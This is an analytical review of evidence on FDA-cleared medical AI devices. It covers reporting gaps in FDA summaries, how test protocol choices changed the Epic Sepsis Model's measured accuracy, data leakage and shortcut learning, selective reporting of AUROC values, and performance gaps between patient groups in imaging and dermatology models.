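Figures on study design can also be accurate yet leave very different impressions, depending on the denominator. Windecker and colleagues counted 41 devices with a prospective study, meaning one that collected data after the study began, and 12 with a randomized trial. These 53 devices make up 22% of those whose summary gave the study's design, 10% of those with any clinical study and 6% of the whole list.

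Auditors can also disagree about the same documents. One team found demographic information in the summaries of 31 out of 691 devices, while another found some in 153 out of an almost identical set of 692. The sets are too similar to explain a fivefold difference, so the teams must have used different definitions or read the documents differently. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that most summaries contain no subgroup results. The audits also aren't several independent confirmations of that finding, because the teams read largely the same summaries.

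Some devices do not need a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues give the example of software that generates work lists for radiologists, for which sensitivity in women would be meaningless. The right reporting target for the whole list of devices is therefore below 100%, although nobody has worked out how far below.

### Checking the 25% for fairness

Salih and colleagues used a program to search the 1,105 summaries for keywords such as "fairness," "bias" and "usability." Seven researchers then read the passages it found and decided whether each contained real evidence or only a passing mention. For fairness, the evidence could be a subgroup analysis, a step to reduce bias or a comparison of performance between populations.

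The team excluded 586 summaries because they contained no evidence on any of the principles, and calculated its percentages from the other 519. This makes reporting look better than it is, because summaries with no evidence on fairness should still be included in the total. The 130 summaries with evidence on fairness are 25% of the 519 but about 12% of all 1,105.

| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 included | Share of all 1,105 |
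|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27% |
| Universality | 174 | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 2% |

The exclusion rule is also inconsistent. The stated reason for excluding 586 summaries was that they had no evidence on any principle, but 128 of the 519 that the team kept had none either. Salih and colleagues report that 24.7% of summaries contained no evidence. Including the excluded summaries raises that to 65% (714 of 1,105).

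The corrected figures depend on the excluded summaries having no relevant content. The published keywords do not include "sex," "age," "race" or "subgroup," so the program could have missed a table of results for men and women if the surrounding text never mentioned bias or fairness. Salih and colleagues tried to guard against this by reading summaries in which the program found no keywords. If they still missed any relevant summaries, the true share is above 12%.

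There may also be errors in the other direction, because the team's scoring guide lists "randomization of order" as an example of a bias check. Researchers randomize the order in which radiologists read images to keep memory or fatigue from distorting a comparison, not to test whether software works equally well for different patients. A figure of around 12% is still plausible, since it lies between the 8.7% from the audit of 691 devices and the 16% from Windecker and colleagues.

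### Why fairness reporting rose but transparency did not

The share of included summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5% between 2021 and 2025. But Salih and colleagues found no improvement in overall transparency, which they defined as evidence on at least three of the six principles.

The main reason is that other kinds of evidence became less common. Evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%, which almost cancels the 21-point rise for fairness. Universality, which usually meant a test at several sites or on outside data, peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then fell sharply. Traceability and explainability stayed rare throughout. A typical summary from 2021 might have covered robustness and usability, and one from 2025 robustness and fairness, so both would score two out of six.

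The cutoff of three principles also hides some changes. If a company added subgroup results to a summary that had covered only robustness, the summary's score would rise from one to two, but it would still count as having low transparency.

The statistical test was also too weak to rule out a trend. The odds of high transparency rose by an estimated 2% a year, with a confidence interval from a 12% fall to a 19% rise. Over four years, those limits compound to a 40% fall and a doubling.

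Salih and colleagues suggest that fairness reporting rose because regulators were paying more attention to bias. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which recommends reporting subgroup results, would fit this explanation, but the rise began earlier and an audit cannot establish its cause. The size of the rise is also uncertain because the yearly percentages omit the summaries that the team excluded. If the team excluded a larger share in 2025 than in 2021, the increase among all summaries would be smaller.

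Other audits also point to some improvement. Almarie and colleagues found that 15.5% of the summaries from 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity, compared with 3.6% in the review of devices from 1995 to 2023. Different teams did the counting, so their methods may explain part of the increase. In the audit of 1,012 summaries, the average score rose by 0.88 points out of 17, a small but statistically clear gain, after the FDA and two other regulators published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

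*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to analyze 1,227 FDA summaries. The share describing a test at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share describing a prospective test stayed at about 10%. For 78 devices, the model's answers on both points matched human answers 90% of the time, about as often as two people reading the same summaries agreed with each other (91%). However, when the model labeled a test as prospective, the human reader disagreed in 18% of cases.

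Companies are testing their devices at more hospitals, or at least reporting such tests more often. Tests at several sites make it more likely that a result will hold elsewhere, but performance in women or older patients remains largely unknown unless the company reports results for those groups separately.

### From clearance to evidence about patients

A device can detect disease accurately without helping patients, for instance if doctors ignore it or earlier detection does not change treatment. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of benefit for every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They collected the trial registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, looked up each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and searched PubMed for the published results.

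| Stage | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centered main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure rather than a patient-centered outcome, meaning one that patients would notice, such as death, a stroke, a return to the hospital or quality of life. Industry sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants. Nine included a subgroup analysis, most often by sex (five trials) or age (four). Nearly all the trials excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, although doctors may use the devices on both groups.

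The study's title overstates what its method can support. The team found three devices with such evidence, but its search could easily miss others because it relied on the FDA's page to give a registration number. It probably missed the MASAI trial of Transpara, which is registered and took place entirely in Sweden. The team's list has no trials conducted solely in one country outside the United States, and only one whose location is unknown. The search found trials for only three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

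Other audits confirm that the search was narrow. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective or randomized studies on a much shorter list. The audit of 691 devices searched for papers using product and company names, and found at least one paper for 39% of the devices. Most of those papers probably concerned accuracy, however, and few products have had a trial like MASAI. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of ten studies of patient-centered outcomes, only about 2% of devices would have one.

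The study also describes all 34 trials as prospective, although its own breakdown lists four as retrospective. As the paper states, it had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it does not show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other medical devices.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies test a device on diverse stored data before clearance, on at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and on at least 2,000 in a trial of patient-centered outcomes afterward. They justify 500 by noting that most current trials are smaller, which does not show that 500 is enough. If 10% of 500 patients have the disease, a study would include about 25 sick patients of each sex, far fewer than the 139 needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. A trial of 2,000 would also be too small for many outcomes. At the rate of interval cancers in MASAI, it would have about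 two in each group.

It is harder to establish whether devices with less evidence do more harm. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices from the audit by Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose FDA summary did not mention clinical studies.

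This threefold difference shrinks once other features are taken into account. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The ranges around these estimates (1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%) overlap almost completely because there were only 43 recalls. A recall is also an imperfect sign of harm. Software that misses more cancers in one group of patients may never be recalled if nobody measures its performance in that group.

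### Missing from the summary or never tested

When a public summary does not report a test, an audit of public documents cannot show whether the company never ran the test or gave the results only to the FDA. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the team that counted the 1,357 devices as saying that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep." Windecker and colleagues note that companies may have supplied information that never became public, and Salih and colleagues warn against treating missing evidence as proof that a company ignored a principle.

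It makes little difference to a hospital whether a company did not test subgroups or tested them and kept the results confidential, since the hospital cannot use results it cannot see. In the first case, the FDA would have to ask for larger or more varied studies. In the second, it could require publication at little extra cost. An audit of the confidential applications could show which case is more common, but only the FDA or someone with its permission could carry it out.

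Sources beyond the FDA's documents fill some of the gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scores 14 medical AI products, including Transpara, on how much information is available about them. The scores ranged from 6% to 61%, and the four products with no scientific papers scored lowest. Information on inputs and outputs was available for all 14 products, but only five had information on where the training data came from, and three on how people had labeled the data.

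Companies have some legitimate reasons for withholding information. A competitor could learn a lot from a detailed account of where a company obtained its images and how experts labeled them. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, which tested a questionnaire on three medical AI tools, mentions business constraints as a major obstacle to openness. Developers also could not disclose some details because outside datasets came with limited information. This evidence is anecdotal because it covers only three tools.

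Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding a finished product's test results. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build the software from the number of sick women in a test and the number the software found. Publishing poor results could still reduce a company's sales, particularly if its rivals published nothing. A rule that applied to every manufacturer would remove that disadvantage.

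## How undisclosed test choices change the results

A published score is useful only if readers know how testers measured it. An evaluation protocol is the set of choices that define a test, such as which patients it includes, what counts as having the disease and how early the model must predict it. Several teams have tested the Epic Sepsis Model under different protocols, and their results show how much these choices can change a score.

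### The first independent test

Epic released the first version of the model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when a team at the University of Michigan published what it described as the first independent validation.

The team applied the model to the records of about 38,500 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the hospital's own alert threshold, which was within the range that Epic suggested. The model set off alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if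 they responded only to each patient's first alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains why his team's results differed from Epic's. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores that came too late. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

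In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold and had not done the tuning a hospital needs before using the model. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

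The threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on it. Raising the threshold would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. EHRIntelligence describes another study that used thresholds of 8 to 10 instead of Michigan's 6. The model became more specific but missed more cases, and clinicians had typically acted on their own suspicions 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the threshold. The 183 patients could have benefited from the alerts, but they were only one in every 38 patients who set one off.

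### Predictions that come after the doctor's

Timing is especially important here because the model's first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and starts antibiotics. The score rises at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. A test that counts every score before 1:00 would credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had already started treatment.

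Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They kept the model and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
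| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers suspect that the model's input data encode clinicians' suspicions of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A company could truthfully publish any of the three AUROCs, and readers who did not know the timing rule could mistake a useless early warning for a good one.

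The two lower figures may somewhat understate performance, however, because Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score.

### The second version

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. It also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, which did better at every site. When they counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant orders, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to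 0.90, much better than the chance-level performance that Kamran and colleagues found. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

The old version's results also show that a model has no single true AUROC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of that version into an AUROC of 0.65, but estimates that 99.7% of the variation between results was due to real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't learn much from this average about what to expect.

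Even the version number does not fully identify the software. All four health systems had adjusted the new version to fit their own past patients before using it, so they were testing four slightly different models. Wong and colleagues point out that their results therefore do not show how the model performs without this adjustment.

### Which patients and which definition

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They scored the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis and reported separate results for patients admitted from the emergency department.

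| Definition of sepsis | AUROC, all 198,494 visits | AUROC, 43,247 admissions through the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's, for judging hospital quality | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| International consensus, for research | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| CDC's, for tracking sepsis | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 for the same software, hospitals and period. Much of the difference between the columns comes from people who went home from the emergency department. They made up 68% of visits, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis by the research definition. Most were probably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so including them raised the score.

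The choice of patients also affects comparisons between studies. The 2021 Michigan test included only patients admitted to the hospital, while Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. Comparing the old 0.63 with the new 0.82 to 0.92 therefore exaggerates the improvement. Wong and colleagues made the fair comparison by testing both versions on the same patients.

The definition that gave the highest AUROC did not give the highest share of correct alerts. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about 7% of flagged patients had sepsis by Medicare's definition and 11% by the research definition, mainly because fewer than half as many patients meet Medicare's definition.

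Exclusions can also hide differences between hospitals. Wong and colleagues excluded patients without an early blood count. If those patients had counted as missed, sensitivity would have fallen from 60% to about 54% at Emory, 51% in Oregon and 48% in Cleveland, compared with 42% at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the new version relied on clinicians' suspicions, and the result depended on which sign of suspicion they used. Under the research definition, excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. Excluding scores after the first order for lactate, another blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Their conclusion that performance did not significantly worsen before clinicians recognized sepsis is therefore too favorable.

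### One score per patient or one per prediction

Because the model keeps updating its score, testers have to decide whether to grade it once per patient or once per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, graded the model's second version both ways at three Boston-area hospitals.

Tuttle and colleagues graded the predictions per patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They also graded each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which gave an average AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a while to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated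 eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also graded individual predictions, but their AUROCs for sepsis within 12 hours were much higher, between 0.75 and 0.85. Two differences may explain part of this gap. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study had adjusted the model to local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested it unadjusted. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and then averaged them.

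The choice does not always have such a large effect. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) covers a different sepsis model and 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Grading every prediction gave an AUROC of 0.67, and grading by the highest score gave a similar result, but grading a single prediction at a fixed time before sepsis gave 0.61. Because the size of the effect varies, readers cannot correct for an unstated method by subtracting a standard amount.

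### The same patients in training and test data

Developers usually divide their data at random into a training set and a test set. If each patient contributed several images or recordings, the same patient can end up in both sets. The model can then score well by recognizing patients instead of the disease. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during development.

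Suppose 100 people each make ten voice recordings, and the developer randomly sets aside a fifth of the recordings for testing. Practically every test recording will come from someone whose other recordings were used to train the model. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a study of Parkinson's disease that avoided this by putting all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Its accuracy was 83% to 87%, lower than in many studies that divided recordings at random. Those studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much random division raises accuracy.

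Leakage can also happen when no patient is in both the training and test sets. If developers use the whole dataset to choose which measurements the model includes, the test patients have influenced the model. A report can address both problems in two sentences, stating that no patient appears in both sets and that the developers made every modeling decision using only the training data.

### Models that recognize the hospital

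A model can learn to recognize where an image came from if the source predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way as several teams that had reported high accuracy in detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

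The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Giving a negative image the marker from a positive one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and these swaps had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The loss remained when they used simpler models and when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

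External validation exposed this problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss others. Their models could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from the new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass external validation. Beam direction can also matter for legitimate reasons. Bissoto and colleagues tested a model for enlarged hearts whose sensitivity was 59% when the beam entered from the back and 46% when it entered from the front, so its overall sensitivity depends on the proportion of each type of image in the test. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how hospitals took and processed the images.

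### Picking the best score

Testers who try several protocols can publish only the best result. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.78 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The best of 20 independent estimates would be about 0.82 on average. Repeated analyses of the same patients are not independent, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but still misleading.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs of such practices in 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of 96,986 papers. Researchers often call a model good or excellent when its AUROC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. If nobody aimed for them, a graph of the published values should be smooth. White and colleagues found too many values just above each threshold and too few just below.

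Some researchers may reanalyze their data until the AUROC passes a threshold, for example by removing patients who are hard to classify or by changing the outcome. Journals' preference for good results could also produce an excess of AUROCs just above the threshold, but the same excess appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results. Authors may still have left disappointing results out of their abstracts or never submitted them. The excess shows a problem across the literature, but readers cannot use it to identify which papers exaggerate.

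Many abstracts also leave out confidence intervals. About 92,500 of the values that White and colleagues collected were limits of these intervals, two for each interval, so only about 22% of the AUROCs had an interval. The full papers may report more, because abstracts are short. An interval would show readers that an AUROC of 0.81 might easily have been 0.77, but it would not correct for choosing the best of 20 analyses.

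### Settling the protocol in advance

Preregistration, or publicly filing a study's plan before the study begins, lets readers see whether the team later changed its main outcome or never published its results. It takes little time, though it may show competitors what a company is working on. It is less reliable for tests on stored data, because a team can look at the results first and register afterward. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (Collins, 2025) notes that registration and protocols are rare in studies of prediction models but normal in clinical trials.

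A registry entry can be too brief to specify the choices that changed the sepsis scores. A dated protocol can set out the exclusions, reference standard, threshold, timing rule and software version, which makes it hard for the team to switch unnoticed to an option that produces better scores. Writing a protocol takes longer, and the team loses some freedom to respond to surprises. The team can still change the plan if it reports what it changed and why.

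A locked test set consists of data that the developers cannot see until they have finished the system. This prevents them from training on the test patients or adjusting the model until it does well on them. It also leaves less data for training, which matters most when the disease is rare. The protection weakens when the set is reused, because a developer who tests ten versions on it and keeps the best is again choosing which score to report.

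Shared code shows exactly how the testers applied their protocol, so other researchers can look for mistakes or repeat the analysis with a different definition of the disease. It does not show analyses that the team ran and deleted, and preparing code for others takes work. Collins cites a review of 228 papers on models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, in which 70% did not report the model itself, so nobody else could use or test it. Since May 2024, the *BMJ* has required authors to state whether they share their code.

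### Trade secrets, privacy and leaked test sets

Companies may object that this much disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Epic denied in 2021 that its model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures, but this did not help outside researchers or patients. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the Michigan study suggested that developers of complex models either publish the performance, the inputs and the settings of their tests, or provide code and data on request.

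A company can also keep the model confidential and publish only the test protocol and analysis code, which would show how it defined sepsis and which scores it counted. Collins accepts that commercial reasons may prevent some sharing and asks authors to declare what they are withholding.

Patient privacy is a stronger reason for withholding data. Tuttle and colleagues could not release theirs because of ethics board restrictions. Wong and colleagues worked around this problem by having each health system analyze its own patients and combining only the results. Outsiders still have to trust that every site applied the definitions the same way, which shared code would help them check.

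Publishing test data can also make later tests less reliable, because developers may train new models on it, even by accident. As a compromise, an independent body could keep the data private, run each company's software on it and publish the results with the full protocol. The company would not have to reveal its model, and the patients' records would stay in one place. The body would need funding, and it would have to limit how often a company could try again and regularly add data from new patients as equipment and treatment change.

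Hospitals can avoid leaks without a secret dataset by testing a model on patients who arrive after it is finished. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from early 2023, tested it on patients from March to August 2024 and left it unchanged throughout the test. This method takes several months, during which the hospital has to run software that does not yet help anyone.

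## Tests that measure performance gaps between groups of patients

Few journal papers and FDA summaries give results by patient group, so most of the evidence on performance gaps comes from academic teams that ran their own tests. They mainly used public collections of X-rays and skin photographs, which other researchers can reanalyze. Later tests have confirmed some gaps and changed the explanation for others.

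### Three influential studies and what later tests found

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It ranked patients by predicted health care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team and the developer then tried predicting health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

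A new tool can also err in the opposite direction from its predecessor. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes an algorithm that underdiagnosed children from marginalized groups, whereas the original diagnostic measures overdiagnosed children.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The models predicted whether an X-ray had "no finding," meaning none of the diseases on a list, and the team measured how often sick patients wrongly received this label. In the Boston X-rays, these errors were more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The error rate was often higher still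 for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In X-rays from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health, the models instead missed disease more often in men and in patients over 80, although the result for the oldest group relied on only 37 images.

Alluhaibi collected published sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points between groups defined by sex, age or race in the Boston and Stanford X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero detected three findings about as well as radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than theirs did. On 39,053 Spanish X-rays, the gap between men and women exceeded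 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of the extreme figures come from few cases, including the largest sex gap, which was 24 points for multiple nodules and was based on only 102 cases.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models are worse at recognizing disease in some groups or whether a shared threshold suits some groups better than others. They built 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings and set each threshold to catch 80% of cases overall. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant race gap in AUROC. But false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the groups with the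 highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

The groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, and the median sensitivity was 50% and 70%, respectively. This suggests that the models generally gave Hispanic patients lower scores, which made the same threshold harder for them to reach. However, the AUROC results do not prove that the models recognize disease equally well in every group. In Boston, an AUROC gap had to reach about 8 points to count as significant. The median gap was 6 points, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

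Combining patients from different hospitals can make race gaps appear. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so comparing these groups partly meant comparing hospitals.

Tests can also mislead when they treat several images of one patient as independent evidence. In one experiment, race was randomly reassigned among patients so that any gap would be due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a significant gap in false alarm rates 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients reduced this to the expected 5%. Reports should therefore give results for each hospital and state the number of patients in each group, not just the number of images.

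Performance often differs more between age groups than between races or sexes. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports average error-rate gaps of 0.17 for age, 0.07 for race and 0.05 for sex. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, 64 of the 117 models had significant age gaps in AUROC within hospitals. Age can also create apparent gaps between other groups. Most differences between insurance types were no longer significant when the team compared patients of similar age, because patients on Medicare are mostly older.

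*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) tested three skin cancer models on 440 photographs from Stanford clinics. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, and the team matched lesions on dark skin with similar ones on light skin. DeepDerm found 69% of the cancers on light skin (about 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (about 11 of 48). The 95% confidence intervals, 55% to 80% and 13% to 37%, do not overlap. ModelDerm found 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin. The third model missed nearly all the cancers at its original threshold, but its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.72 on light skin and 0.57 on dark skin.

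Uncommon diseases accounted for part of the performance gap between light and dark skin. Without them, ModelDerm's AUROC was about the same on both (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), but DeepDerm still detected 71% of cancers on light skin and only 31% on dark skin. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), the final version of the study, adds that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and that further training on the diverse images closed the models' gap.

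Later studies differ on how much skin tone matters. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier results and found an AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant gap by skin type, but their test could typically detect only AUROC gaps of at least 0.074, so it could easily have missed a gap of 0.07.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, conclude that unfamiliar diseases affect accuracy more than skin tone does. For a model trained on skin cancer images, balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across categories) fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other noncancerous conditions, where guessing would give 0.14. Gaps between skin tones in four models were only 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst-served group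 was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied 2,500 cases from 22 California clinics. According to Kunwor and colleagues, errors in that study also varied more with the type of skin condition than with patients' demographics.

The comparison in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* has weaknesses. In the skin tone test, the model only had to classify lesions as cancerous or not, so guessing would score 0.50, which left less room for a large gap. Each group also had only 55 to 77 test images. The results show that a model can fail badly on unfamiliar diseases, but they do not show that skin tone is unimportant.

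### Three ways that gaps arise

A model can perform worse on a group with few training examples because training adjusts the model to reduce its total error. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training images show light skin and 50 show dark skin. A change that corrects 10 errors on light skin but causes 8 on dark skin reduces the total, so training tends to make that change. The error rate on light skin falls by about 1 percentage point, while the rate on dark skin rises by 16 points.

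The skin cancer results fit this explanation. DeepDerm was trained on data from mostly white patients, while ModelDerm, which had no AUROC gap for common diseases, was trained on data from a mix of white and Asian patients. Alluhaibi found that problems with data representation made up 38% of the sources of bias that researchers described, more than any other category. That doesn't show how often these problems actually caused bias. Almost half of the Boston X-rays came from women, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain why models wrongly labeled women as healthy more often.

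**A biased reference standard.** Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90 of the sick men but only 60 of the sick women, and the dataset records everyone else as healthy. One model copies the doctors exactly. Another finds 90% of the sick patients of each sex, whether or not a doctor diagnosed them, and flags no healthy people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
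| Copying model: true sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Copying model: measured sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Fairer model: true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Fairer model: measured sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Fairer model: measured positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

The copying model misses 40 sick women, but the records list them as healthy, so the model appears perfect for both sexes. The fairer model finds 36 of those women, and the test counts all 36 as false alarms. A hospital that relied on this subgroup table would choose the model that misses more women.

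*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) used this argument to criticize the chest X-ray study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. That study randomly split the same data into training and test sets, so any bias in the diagnoses would affect both. A model that had learned to underdiagnose a group might then show no gap, and a measured gap cannot establish that the model learned doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups could also explain a gap. At Stanford, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A model that used a single threshold would tend to clear younger women more often, including some who were sick.

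The labels may also have been wrong, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by the same researchers, calls them "silver" labels for this reason. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for different groups of patients.

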